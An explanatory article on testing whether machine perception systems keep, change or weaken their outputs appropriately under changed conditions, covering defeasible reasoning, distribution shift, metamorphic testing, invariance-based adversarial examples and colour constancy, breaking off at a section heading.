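# Evaluating whether AI perception systems revise their outputs appropriately as conditions change

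## What it means for a perception system to revise its output

A perception system turns sensor readings into reports about the surroundings. A camera on a car, for example, delivers an array of pixel values many times a second, and software turns each array into a report such as "pedestrian, twelve metres ahead, slightly to the left". Medical scanners, warehouse robots, drones looking for a place to land and chatbots that answer questions about photographs also contain perception systems. Most of these systems now use machine learning, which means that engineers fit the software to many examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. As a result, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, nobody has a precise specification of where such a system works.

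The conditions around a perception system change, as when night falls, fog comes in, or mud covers a lens. Only some of these changes should alter the system's output, so anyone who wants to test it first needs to work out which ones.

### The property in question and the conditions around it

In a room lit by red lamps, the pixels that show a white wall are red. Someone who asks what colour the wall is wants to know the colour of the paint, so that is the target property, the property the system has to report. The lamps are a background condition, which is any circumstance other than the target property that affects the reading or how far anyone can trust it.

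When fog thickens around a pedestrian standing beside a road, the target property, which is whether a person is there and where, stays the same. But the image loses contrast until the person's pixels hardly differ from the background. A system might correct for the red lamps because they push the reading in a definite direction, but fog mostly destroys information, and no correction can recover information that never reached the camera.

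Philosophers have worried for centuries that how things appear depends on the state of the sense organs and much else besides the features we are trying to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Epistemological Problems of Perception* (2016) traces a family of sceptical arguments to this dependence. For machines, Ferreira and colleagues list sensor faults, such as noise and shifted pixels, and external changes, such as snow, fog, sunset and night.

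Which facts count as background depends on the question. If the question is whether the road is foggy, for example, fog is the target property. An evaluator therefore has to specify the question before judging whether an answer should have changed.

### Keep, change, or weaken

A perception system can respond correctly to a change in three ways. It should keep its output when the target property has stayed the same and the reading still carries enough information to show it, as with a pedestrian in light mist. It should change its output when the evidence supports a different answer, either because the world has changed (the pedestrian walks away) or because better evidence reveals an earlier mistake (someone switches off the red lamps and the wall turns out to be white). It should lower its confidence, or decline to answer, when the evidence is no longer enough to determine the answer.

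Lowering confidence is a matter of degree. In discussing work by the philosopher Jessie Munton, the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Perceptual Experience and Perceptual Justification* (2015) gives the example of someone looking at a snowman in a park as the fog clears. Each successive look justifies the belief that a snowman is there a little more. If the fog thickened instead, the justification should weaken just as gradually.

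A perception system's output should match what the evidence supports, which may differ from what is true. If the fog is so dense that the image would look the same with or without a pedestrian, reporting "pedestrian" at full confidence is the wrong response to that image, even if a pedestrian is there.

Withholding too often makes a system impractical, though. Ferreira and colleagues describe an emergency braking system that should stop the car for a pedestrian but only slow it slightly for a moving vehicle. A car that stopped for every object it could not identify would be useless as transport. The system's output must also include a way to reject an input. Ferreira and colleagues cite a system for labelling street scenes whose fixed list of categories did not include dogs. When a dog crosses the road, every available label is wrong, and the only good response is to reject the input.

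### Evidence against the answer and evidence against the reading

Changes in conditions often call for less confidence but seldom for a different answer, and a distinction drawn by the philosopher John Pollock explains why. If a wall looks grey, that is a reason to believe it is grey, but the reason is defeasible, meaning that further information can take away its force without showing that the wall did not look grey. For example, the wall may be white and dimly lit. In *Defeasible Reasoning*, Pollock sorts such information into two kinds. Rebutting evidence is a reason to think the conclusion is false. Undercutting evidence is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. Suppose an ornithologist tells you that not all swans are white, and a reliable friend then tells you the ornithologist is incompetent. Your friend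 has taken away your reason to believe the ornithologist's claim, but has given you no reason to think that all swans are white.

Red lamps work like the friend's remark. Learning that the lamps are red provides no evidence about the paint, since red walls look red under red light too. Likewise, fog on the road is no reason to think the road is empty. In both cases, someone who learns only of the condition should become less confident in the original answer. A system that goes from "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" as the fog thickens has treated a loss of evidence as evidence of absence. It is easy to build in this error by accident, because many detectors output a box only when a score passes a threshold. An empty output can then mean either "nobody there" or "cannot tell", and the rest of the vehicle cannot distinguish the two.

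More information can justify a judgment about the wall's colour. Suppose a sheet of paper, known to be white, hangs on the wall and looks exactly the same reddish shade. There is now positive reason to think the wall is white. As Pollock and Oved explain in *Vision, Knowledge, And The Mystery Link*, a change in lighting tends to shift all colours the same way, so when the lighting changes, judgments about whether two things match in colour are more reliable than judgments about what colour either one is. But under pure red light, a red sheet and a white sheet can look alike, so the comparison doesn't show what colour the wall is, and withholding judgment is correct again.

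*Perceiving and Reasoning about a Changing World* (Pollock, 1998), written for designers of artificial agents as well as philosophers, gives a rule for how much confidence should fall when conditions make perception less reliable. Every reason has a strength r between 0 and 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5(r + 1) that the conclusion is true. If an agent's vision is right 95% of the time in normal conditions, its reports have strength 0.9. If the agent learns that it is right only 70% of the time in fog like the current fog, the strength drops to 2(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.4. At 50% the strength is zero, and how something looks no longer supports any belief about it. When several conditions each lower reliability, such as fog and a dirty lens, the agent should use the lowest figure unless it knows how reliable it is under the combination. Its reliability under both may be better than under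 either alone if the two effects cancel.

The rule works only for sensible categories of circumstance, and Pollock admits to having no general solution to this problem. Wearing rose-coloured glasses makes red-looking things less likely to be red, while having been born in the first second of the twentieth century makes no difference. But nearly everyone in the combined category "wearing rose-coloured glasses or born in that second" is wearing the glasses, so reliability in that category is low. The rule would therefore require someone born in that second to distrust their eyesight, even if it was good and they weren't wearing the glasses. Testers face a milder version of the same problem, since a reliability figure for "adverse weather" measured mostly in blizzards is a poor guide to reliability in drizzle.

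Rebutting evidence can also leave a system with nothing to report. In Pollock's example, two equally trusted people disagree about whether it is raining outside, and the listener should form no belief either way. A vehicle is in the same position when its camera indicates a pedestrian and its equally reliable radar indicates an empty road.

Later philosophers have mostly kept the distinction and argued over how undercutting works. McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, notes that one fact can in principle both rebut a conclusion and undercut the evidence for it. For example, learning that a picture comes from a motorway in heavy fog makes a pedestrian less likely and the picture less trustworthy. McGrath also discusses an objection by Scott Sturgeon, who holds that undercutting depends on what one believes about one's own sources. In his example, a milk taster thinks she is judging by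 taste but is actually judging by smell. When she is wrongly told that her sense of smell is unreliable, she still believes the milk is fine, and Sturgeon thinks she is entitled to. McGrath sides with Pollock where a conclusion is inferred from other beliefs, but concedes that Pollock's account has a problem with immediate perceptual judgments. Similarly, if a vehicle's software records a radar-based estimate as coming from another sensor, a radar fault warning will not lower its confidence in that estimate. A test of outputs can catch this failure without resolving the philosophical dispute.

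### Which systems, and in what sense they revise

An image classifier assigns one label to a whole picture. An object detector finds several objects in a picture and gives each a location, a label and a score. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text, typically by joining an image encoder to a language model through a connecting layer. Sensor fusion combines data from several instruments into one estimate, often because each instrument misses information that another can supply. A laser, for example, measures the distance to an obstacle but cannot by itself distinguish a pedestrian from a vehicle.

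"Revise" means different things for different designs. Many systems have fixed parameters (the numbers set during training) and process each input afresh. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) tests vision-language models in this way. Given an image x and a question q, the model assigns each answer option o a score, log P(o | x, q), and the option with the highest score is its answer. If the model receives an image of a clear road and then one of a foggy road as separate queries, it retains nothing from the first computation that the second could overturn. "Revision" here is only shorthand for a difference between the outputs for two inputs. Whether a stable pattern of such differences amounts to a disposition like a person's is a further question.

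Other systems retain memory between inputs, such as a vehicle that tracks objects from frame to frame or a VLM that receives a second photograph in the same conversation as the first. These systems can revise in the literal sense, because a new reading can replace an earlier estimate. Pollock's treatment begins by dating each percept. "Pedestrian at noon" and "no pedestrian at one minute past" do not conflict, because the world has changed in between. To connect the two moments, an agent must also presume that things stay the same between looks. For example, when you compare two clock towers by reading one and then turning to read the other, you assume that the first clock has not jumped ahead in the meantime.

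Memory can change which response is correct. A fixed model given a single frame of dense fog should withhold a report. But there is good reason for a tracker that clearly saw a standing pedestrian two seconds earlier to keep reporting the pedestrian for a while.

In a third group of systems, the parameters themselves change during use. For example, test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to the inputs it receives, without anyone supplying correct answers. The same image can then produce different outputs at different times. Pollock and Oved describe something similar in people. The lens of the eye yellows with age, too slowly to notice. After cataract surgery, white things look blue and red things look purple, but over time everything comes to seem normal again. On their account, the patient now takes a different appearance to be the look of red.

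### Distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers usually discuss changing conditions at the level of whole datasets. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. Here x is the input, y is the correct answer, p is the training distribution and q is the distribution in use. A joint distribution factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y), and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives the main kinds of shift by keeping one factor the same in p and q and letting the other differ.

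In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes, q(x) ≠ p(x), but the relation between input and answer stays the same, q(y | x) = p(y | x). *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images that has to work at night.

In prior probability shift, the classes become more or less frequent, q(y) ≠ p(y), but each class looks the same as before, q(x | y) = p(x | y). For example, if a camera is moved from a school street to a ring road, pedestrians become rare but look no different. This should change the system's confidence in its answers to unclear images. Suppose a grey smudge is four times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when none is. If half of all scenes contain a pedestrian, a scene with the smudge has an 80% chance of containing one. If only one scene in twenty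 does, the chance is about 17%, even though the pixels are identical.

In concept shift, the relation between input and correct answer changes, q(y | x) ≠ p(y | x), while the inputs stay the same. For example, suppose a system learns to judge distance from apparent size with one lens and is then fitted with a longer one. It can receive the same picture as before, but the correct distance is now different.

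Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift, and the names for the kinds vary. Ferreira and colleagues, for example, distinguish "semantic shift", in which familiar categories appear with unfamiliar attributes, as when a pedestrian detector trained in summer encounters people in winter coats. It also matters whether a theory allows one input to have more than one possible answer. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) does, by drawing the answer y from a distribution for each input x, where older theories used a function that gives each x a single y. Dense fog requires a distribution, because if every image had exactly one answer, nothing about the image itself could make it correct to withhold one.

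A distribution shift is a change across a population of inputs, but a perception system revises its output in particular cases. Ferreira and colleagues warn that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data can be dangerous. They would judge a safety monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, regardless of which distribution the inputs came from.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Researchers usually report robustness as the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary images and its accuracy on altered ones. That difference can be small even when many answers change, as Wani and colleagues' results for Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, show. They took about 3,500 pictures with multiple-choice questions and shifted each picture slightly in several ways, which made 27,944 altered images. Accuracy went only from 61.7% to 61.4%, because the 694 right answers that became wrong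 were nearly offset by 618 wrong answers that became right. Neither kind of change was warranted, since the shifts altered nothing relevant to the questions.

Larger models show a version of this. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) slightly changed the exposure of pictures in science questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had similar accuracy on the unaltered pictures, at 93.2% and 91.8%, but their answer-flip rates were 9.6% and 21.7%. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) had already found that shifts of a few pixels changed the answers of older models such as GPT-4o. Flip rates from different papers can't be compared directly, because they depend on how many variants each picture gets and what counts as a flip. For example, in Wani and colleagues' sliding test, the answer changed in 6.2%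 of trials, but 16.8% of pictures had at least one change.

Accuracy also does not measure the third correct response. Two systems may each get 70 of 100 foggy images right, but one reports 95% confidence on every image while the other reports low confidence on most of the 30 it gets wrong. Their accuracy is the same, and only a check of calibration, the match between confidence and the share of correct answers, would reveal the difference. A fall in accuracy is also not necessarily a fault, since no system could stay accurate in fog that hides everything, except by luck.

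Counting flips instead does not solve the problem, because a system that never changed its answers would score perfectly. Jung and colleagues state that their measure of recovery rewards a return to the model's original answer even when that answer was wrong. This suits their purpose of measuring stability, but would not suit a test of appropriateness. To test appropriateness, an evaluator has to take each scene before and after a known change and specify in advance how the two outputs should relate. Software testers call such a rule a metamorphic relation.

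## Building a test from matched inputs that differ in one condition

Software testers came up with metamorphic relations to check programs whose correct output nobody can look up. Suppose a program f should compute sines and the tester has no table of sines. The tester still knows that sin(x) = sin(x + 2π), so f(x) and f(x + 2π) should agree, and any x for which they differ exposes a bug. Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, write such a relation as

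ir(x₁, x₂) → or(f(x₁), f(x₂))

The input relation, *ir*, defines how the two inputs differ, and the output relation, *or*, defines how their outputs should compare. A pair of inputs violates the overall relation if the inputs satisfy *ir* but their outputs do not satisfy *or*.

Perception systems raise the same problem, because nobody can write down the correct reading of every street in every light. But it is often clear how a reading should respond to a known change. *MarMot* (2023), a paper on monitoring self-driving software, gives an example in which an evaluator brightens a picture slightly and expects almost the same output. Passing such a test does not prove the system correct, since even a sine program that returned zero for every input would pass the test above.

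### From a condition to a score

The evaluator first chooses a condition to vary, such as brightness, and how far to vary it. The evaluator then produces matched pairs, each with an input x and a version T(x) that differs only in that condition. Before running the system, the evaluator writes down how its report f(x) and its confidence in that report, c(x), should compare with f(T(x)) and c(T(x)).

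If the change T does not affect the target property and the evidence is still good enough, f(T(x)) should equal f(x). For numerical outputs, the requirement becomes |f(T(x)) − f(x)| ≤ ε, with the tolerance ε fixed in advance.

If the change T alters the target property, the outputs should satisfy f(T(x)) = g(f(x)), where g is the effect the change should have on the output. Mirroring an image w pixels wide should move a pedestrian from horizontal position u to w − u, and pasting in one more pedestrian should raise the pedestrian count by one. Sometimes the evaluator knows only the direction of the effect, as in f(T(x)) < f(x).

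If the change destroys evidence, confidence should fall, so that c(T(x)) < c(x). Once the reading contains no evidence of the target, the system should decline to answer.

Evaluators can grade fog by visibility in metres. Thin mist and dense fog call for different relations, so evaluators have to specify the visibility range over which each relation holds.

The last step is to run the system on both inputs and score the pair. The simplest score is pass or fail, but Yousefizadeh and colleagues also measured how badly each pair violated the relation. Their driving simulator's behavior varies between runs, so they reran any test with a violation score above 0.2 twice and kept the median of the three scores.

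### Excessive sensitivity and excessive invariance

A system is excessively sensitive if its output changes when the target property has not, and excessively invariant if its output stays the same when the target property has changed. An evaluator needs to measure both errors, on different sets of pairs, because a classifier that answered "cat" to every picture would show only excessive invariance. Declining to answer because fog has hidden the target is neither error, so the target should remain detectable in both inputs of each pair.

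Researchers once concentrated on sensitivity. They studied adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model fail, usually by changes too small for a person to notice. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) argued that this was half of the problem. They compare a classifier D with an oracle o, in practice usually a person, that supplies the true label. In the familiar failure, altering an input x to x* changes the classifier's output but not the true label, so D(x*) ≠ D(x) while o(x*) = o(x). In the neglected failure, the true label changes but the classifier's output does not, so D(x*) = D(x) while o(x*) ≠ o(x).

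To show how severe the neglected failure can be, the researchers built an image classifier that can run backwards. It converts each picture into a long list of numbers, uses 1,000 of them to score the 1,000 categories of ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), and ignores the rest. Because the network loses no information, the researchers could combine the 1,000 scores from one picture with the ignored numbers from another and run the network in reverse to produce a new picture. The new picture looked like the second one, yet the classifier gave all 1,000 categories exactly the same probabilities as it had for the first. A similar attack on ResNet-152, a standard network that cannot run backwards, produced nearly matching scores, so the reversible design was not the cause.

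Jacobsen and colleagues attributed much of the problem to the usual training objective, cross-entropy, which rewards a network for assigning high probability to the right label. If a few features are enough to do that on the training pictures, training doesn't push the network to use the others, and its output may not change when they do. To fix this, they trained a second classifier to predict the label from the ignored numbers, while training the main network to make that prediction impossible.

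### Why a fixed radius goes wrong

A common defence against excessive sensitivity is to train a model to give the same label to every image within some distance ε of each training image. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) explains how this defence creates the opposite error. Suppose image x has the label y, and the nearest image with a different label lies at distance ε*. If ε is at least ε*, a model that has learned to give the label y to every image within ε of x will mislabel that other image. A smaller ε removes this error, but some images farther than ε from x may still have the label y, and the training does nothing to help the model label them correctly.

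One radius could prevent both errors only if images with the same label were always closer together than images with different labels. Distances between pixel values do not meet this condition. Tramèr and colleagues show a photograph of a goldfinch and two altered versions that are equally far from it, one with a pineapple in the bird's place and one with faint random noise. There is little hope of finding a distance measure that does meet the condition, because anyone who had one could label a new image by copying the label of its nearest neighbour. Finding such a measure is therefore as hard as solving the classification task.

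The researchers tested the argument on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, because it was the only vision task for which anyone had made models robust to sizeable changes. For each of 100 digits, an algorithm found the most similar training image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and altered the original to look more like it. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and ordinary digits. When no pixel could change by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, most of the labellers agreed on a new label for 37% of the algorithm's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

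The researchers then tested a published model that was mathematically proven to keep the correct original label for 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the algorithm's 100 images, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time, about the same as guessing among ten digits. The proof was sound, but under its definition the original label remained correct even after the digit had changed.

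Among the algorithm's images that people had relabelled at this limit, an ordinarily trained network with no defence matched people's labels 51% of the time, while a well-known robust model matched them 8% of the time. Models trained to withstand larger changes did worse than models trained to withstand smaller ones. These differences don't appear in ordinary test accuracy, because MNIST digits are centred and tidy and the collection may contain no such in-between shapes. In MNIST, even the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8, although it is a poor clue in handwriting generally.

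Training on shifted and rotated digits brought the models closer to the human labels, but those trained against large changes still did worse than the undefended network. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports more success. Its network became fairly robust to both kinds of adversarial example, provided that training mixed them together instead of presenting one kind after the other. That work relied on human labels because the earlier algorithm often assigns the wrong ones, which fits the 37% figure above. The result is consistent with the argument about the radius, since a network that learns from examples of real label changes no longer depends on distance alone. Evaluators can similarly define a test by what the change does to the scene, because the size of the change in pixels is a poor guide to whether the output should change.

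### Choosing relations for driving

Some driving software converts camera images directly into steering and speed, so evaluators write relations for those outputs. *DeepTest* (2017), an early example, starts from the rule that the steering angle should not change much when the same road appears in different light or weather, or with some blur. Allowing too little change produces many false alarms, because slightly different angles can be equally safe, but allowing too much misses real faults. *DeepTest* ties the allowed change to the model's error on the original images, which reduces false alarms but makes the test easier for less accurate models to pass.

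Yousefizadeh and colleagues used eleven relations to compare two versions of a driving system in simulation. Five require the car to slow down, for example when day turns to night, when sunshine turns to rain, or when a pedestrian appears at the roadside. The other six require a car that is avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when, say, the obstacle changes speed or other road users appear.

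Zhang, Kantarci and Siddique (2025), in *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used an image generator to add snow to road scenes without changing the direction of the lane. They required the system's output for the altered image to stay within a fixed margin of its output for the original. A test can still require a car to slow down in rain, because bad weather is a reason to drive more slowly but does not change the road's direction. An evaluator therefore needs a separate relation for each output. Zhang and colleagues also describe a stricter version that requires the system's uncertainty about the altered image to stay below a threshold. That suits light snow, but in a blizzard it would penalise a system for becoming unsure when it should.

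Violations of the snow relation had some value for predicting crashes. Zhang and colleagues used them to predict 141 of 196 crashes in a simulator (72%), with 72 false alarms. Relations on speed are harder to interpret as tests of perception, because a car that fails to slow down at night may have detected the darkness correctly but have a poor rule for responding to it.

### Who decides, and what the edit really changed

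Someone has to judge whether each relation is correct. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence with Human Expertise* (2025) examines relations that ChatGPT proposed, including that a detector should find the same objects when the background changes and should still detect objects that are partly hidden. Both are reasonable up to a point; for example, a detector can hardly be faulted for missing a pedestrian when only an elbow is visible.

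Liang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *AUTOMT*, use language models to convert traffic rules from Germany and California into relations. Three specialists in this kind of testing rated the results, and more than 93% of the ratings for each region were "agree" or "strongly agree". The objections mostly concerned missing preconditions. One relation required a car to slow down when a 50 km/h sign appears, which makes no sense if the car is already driving at 40. Another required a car to keep its current speed when a green light appears, so a stationary car would have to stay where it was. Liang and colleagues address this by applying each relation only to scenes that suit it.

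Ordinary drivers agreed with the relations less often. Fifteen licensed drivers judged whether the software's response was reasonable in 118 pairs of videos, and their judgments agreed with the relations in 66.2% of cases. In one disputed case, the software violated the relation by keeping a steady speed after snow appeared, but the drivers thought the road looked safe enough. In another, the car slowed for a red light, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop. The drivers also disagreed with each other, so some of the mismatch reflects uncertainty about what counts as good driving. Relations that follow from geometry, such as the one for mirrored pictures, are much harder to dispute.

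A sound relation is useless if the edited image doesn't show the intended change. In automatic checks, only 41% of Liang and colleagues' edited German scenes and 48% of their Californian ones were valid, mainly because the image editor often failed to make the requested change. Edits based on relations written by experts had the same problem. The editor can also change more than it should. When it added a group of pedestrians to one scene, it removed some trees to make room. Liang and colleagues consider the test still valid because the trees did not matter to the driving task. That may be true for a rule about slowing for pedestrians, but if the software's output had changed, nobody could be certain whether the pedestrians or the missing trees had caused it.

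### Ways of changing the conditions

The easiest way to change conditions is to add blur or noise to existing pictures or change their contrast, as ImageNet-C and its successors do. Both pictures in a pair come from the same photograph, so they differ only in the change the evaluator makes, and the evaluator controls its strength. But altering a finished photograph does not exactly reproduce the effects of taking one in poor conditions.

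In *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) changed the camera settings instead. They arranged 100 tabletop scenes in a blacked-out room, each with two to five objects of one kind, such as cups or keyboards. They photographed every scene from a tripod in bright and dim light, using every combination of shutter speed, aperture and light sensitivity except those that made the picture almost entirely black or white. They then tested 52 models on the resulting 37,558 photographs.

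Many combinations of settings let the same amount of light reach the sensor, so the collection contains groups of photographs that look almost identical. Kotseruba and Tsotsos count a model as inconsistent on a group if the standard deviation of its scores exceeds their mean. Even the five best image classifiers were inconsistent on nearly 10% of these groups, and some models were inconsistent on more than 20%. If a model is right on a share p of the photographs in a group, the mean is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), which exceeds the mean only when p is below one half. A group in which the model gets nine photographs right and one wrong has a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.3, so it does not count. The share of groups in which a model gets some photographs right and others wrong could therefore be much higher than the reported figures.

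Larger changes in exposure lowered every classifier's accuracy, but by very different amounts. One large model still scored over 70% on pictures that were nearly black. People shown the darkest pictures for a fifth of a second did no better than chance on questions about them, and many responded that they could not tell. Pixel values may carry information that a person cannot see, so an evaluator cannot judge by eye when a system should withhold an answer. SNAP is limited to one camera, two light levels, and objects set against a plain grey cloth.

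*ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) kept the objects in pictures and changed what surrounded them. It used 4,952 pictures from COCO, a standard collection for object detection, to make 131,885 altered versions by moving, resizing or rotating an object, or by replacing the background with a plain colour, a gradient or soft noise. It also placed single objects in photographs of real places, and tested five detectors on the results. Compared with the original pictures, missed objects rose by 90% to 227%, depending on the detector. Total detections fell by 31% to 44%, and false detections also fell. The errors were mostly missed objects, and the detectors seldom mistook a displaced object for something else.

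There might be a good excuse for some of this, since a cow-like blur is less likely to be a cow in a kitchen than in a field. To examine the effect of setting, Zlotnikov and colleagues measured how strongly each kind of object o goes with each kind of place p:

NPMI(o, p) = log₂[P(o, p) / (P(o)P(p))] / (−log₂ P(o, p))

The P terms are the shares of pictures that contain the object, show the place, or do both. The score runs from −1, for things that never occur together, through 0, for unrelated things, to 1. Pizza scores 0.87 with pizzerias and −0.18 with Zen gardens. The detectors missed the fewest objects at middling scores and more at both ends. If they were sensibly using the setting as a clue, they should have missed fewer objects as the score rose.

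Pasted objects can look wrong for reasons unrelated to setting, such as mismatched lighting. Zlotnikov and colleagues therefore tried other blending methods, which gave the same trends, and also sorted the unedited COCO pictures by score. The detectors again did best in the middle of the range. On a standard measure of detection accuracy, they did 23% to 35% worse in the fifth of cases where object and place fitted least, and 6% to 14% worse where they fitted most. This makes it unlikely that the editing explains everything, but the unedited pictures are not matched pairs and may differ in other ways, such as how crowded they are.

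Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, varied whole driving environments in a simulator. They described each environment by five factors (scene, season, weather, time of day and the other road users) and tested driving models in environments that differed from the training environment in one, two or three of them. On average, going from countryside to city cut driving success by about 31%, as did going from day to night. Replacing cars with animals cut it by 10%, and rain cut it by 7%. Going from autumn to spring cut it by 85%, while going from summer to spring cut it by 15%. An autumn model in the study was trained on a single recorded drive, so a lack of training data may explain some of that difference.

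The effects were not additive. City and night together cut success by 29%, slightly less than either alone, possibly because street lighting makes up for some of the darkness. Going from spring to summer and from day to night together cut success by 81%. An evaluator who tests one factor at a time can identify what causes a failure but cannot predict the effects of combinations. Such broad changes also make the inputs harder to match closely. A country road and a city street differ in more than one way, so these results compare averages over many drives.

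### Why totals hide changes

Comparing two averages ignores the matching, even if an evaluator has carefully matched every pair. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *RoboCasa-Shift* that this can conceal differences within pairs. They tested GR00T N1.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, on four simulated household tasks, such as washing lettuce. The robot attempted each task from 20 fixed starting points, first in normal conditions and then under 12 changes of lighting, camera angle, starting position or blur. Each pair of attempts shared the same objects, layout and instructions. Because the model's movements involve some randomness, each pair also shared a random seed, the number that determines how the random choices turn out.

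When the researchers turned the external camera by up to two degrees, the success rate did not change, but the outcome changed in 8 of the 80 pairs. Four went from success to failure, and four from failure to success.

Of N matched pairs, let a be the number on which the system succeeds both times, b the number on which it succeeds only in normal conditions, and c the number on which it succeeds only after the change. The success rate is (a + b)/N in normal conditions and (a + c)/N after the change, so the net fall is (b − c)/N. The share of pairs whose outcome changed is (b + c)/N. If b = c = 4 and N = 80, the net fall is zero even though the outcome changed for 10% of pairs.

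| Change | Successes lost (b) | Successes gained (c) | Pairs changed | Net fall in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 4 | 4 | 8 of 80 | 0 |
| Camera turned by up to 6° | 21 | 6 | 27 of 80 | 18.8 points |
| Lights at 60% of normal | 5 | 7 | 12 of 80 | −2.5 points |
| Mild blur | 22 | 7 | 29 of 80 | 18.8 points |
| Strong blur | 59 | 0 | 59 of 80 | 73.8 points |

The two success rates alone give very little information about b + c. In normal conditions the robot succeeded in 59 of 80 attempts and failed in 21. If it also succeeded in 59 after a change, every attempt might have ended as before, or all 21 failures might have become successes while 21 successes became failures, for a total of 42 changed outcomes. Only the paired results show which happened. With strong blur the totals are enough to determine b + c, because the robot lost every success and gained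 none.

Wang and colleagues warn that a success gained under changed conditions doesn't necessarily mean the change helped. A slightly different image can lead to a slightly different grip, which may alter the outcome of a long task for reasons that have little to do with lighting or camera angle. Rerunning the normal attempts with new seeds and counting how many outcomes change would show whether 8 in 80 is more than the robot's ordinary variation. The results come from one model in simulation, on four tasks chosen because the model was already fairly good at them. Two other models succeeded in only 1 and 2 of 40 attempts under normal conditions, so they had almost no successes that a change in conditions could disrupt.

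## When the answer should stay the same: changes of light, distance and viewpoint

Some relations require the output to stay the same even though almost every pixel of the input has changed. Vision scientists call the human ability to see objects as stable through such changes perceptual constancy. *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* (Morimoto, 2024) gives the example of a green car that still looks green when its owner returns at dusk, although it reflects different light than it did in the morning. Likewise, a car far down the road still looks full-sized, and a plate seen at an angle looks round although its image is an ellipse.

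### Why one reading fits many scenes

In each colour channel, a camera's reading of a surface is roughly the strength of the light falling on the surface multiplied by the share of it that the surface reflects:

reading = illumination × reflectance

Very different scenes can therefore produce the same reading:

| Scene | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| White wall, reddish lamps | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 30 × 0.9 = 27 | 30 × 0.9 = 27 |
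| Red wall, white lamps | 100 × 0.9 = 90 | 100 × 0.27 = 27 | 100 × 0.27 = 27 |

Many other pairs of light level and reflectance give the same reading, since doubling the light and halving the reflectance leaves it unchanged. No algorithm can determine which pair is real from the wall's pixels alone.

If two surfaces share the same light, dividing one reading by the other cancels the light and leaves the ratio of their reflectances. This gives only relative colours, so a system also needs to know or assume something about at least one surface. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* (Heidari-Gorji, Gil Rodriguez and Gegenfurtner, 2026) describes three clues that people seem to use: the contrast between an object and its immediate surroundings, the brightest thing in view (often white), and the average colour of the scene (often close to grey). Any of these can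 mislead. For example, the average colour of a lawn is green even in white light.

Size and shape raise the same problem. The height of an object's image is proportional to its real height divided by its distance, so a two-metre door ten metres away and a four-metre door twenty metres away produce images of the same height. An image twice as wide as it is tall could come from an upright ellipse or from a circle tilted by 60 degrees. *Color constancy in real-world settings* (Gegenfurtner, Weiss and Bloj, 2024) notes that people's judgments of size can be perfectly constant when there are enough clues to distance, but quite poor when there are few.

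A surface reflects a different share of light at every wavelength, but the eye and most cameras reduce this to three numbers, so two surfaces can match in colour under one light and differ under another. Some researchers have concluded from this that perfect colour constancy is impossible. Gegenfurtner and colleagues checked how often such pairs occur by comparing the colours of 17 everyday objects with 11,302 measured surfaces. For eight of the objects, they found no surface that matched under one light and differed under another, so the problem is probably rare in ordinary rooms.

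### The constancy index

To measure how well a system corrects for the light, researchers compare its error with the error it would have made without any correction:

constancy index = 1 − (remaining error ÷ error with no correction)

Suppose a change of light shifts the reading of a surface by 10 units in some colour space. A system that reported the reading uncorrected would be wrong by 10 units. If the system's answer shifts by only 3 units, the index is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7. An index of 0 means the system made no correction, and 1 means its answer did not change.

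This version of the index counts every error as a failure to correct for the light, even when the error has another cause. Suppose the light shifts the reading 10 units towards red, while the answer moves 3 units in an unrelated direction because the observer's memory is imprecise. The index is again 0.7, although the observer has fully corrected for the light. An alternative, the Brunswick ratio, counts only movement along the direction of the shift caused by the light, so this observer scores 1.

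Gegenfurtner and colleagues simulated an observer with perfect constancy and realistic memory errors. The Brunswick ratio averaged close to 1, but the ordinary index averaged close to 0.8, about the highest value many earlier studies had found in people. Some of people's apparent lack of constancy may therefore have been noise. But the Brunswick ratio ignores sideways errors, so it can be high even when an answer is far off.

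In the same study, people tried to match the colour of something they owned, such as a scarf or a candle, from memory to one of 1,600 chips in an office lit by daylight or tinted daylight. Their Brunswick ratio averaged 0.94, and about half the time they picked the same chip in tinted light as in ordinary daylight. Experiments with flat patches on screens have often given much lower ratios, which makes sense if the surroundings provide most of the information about the light.

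### A network and people on the same task

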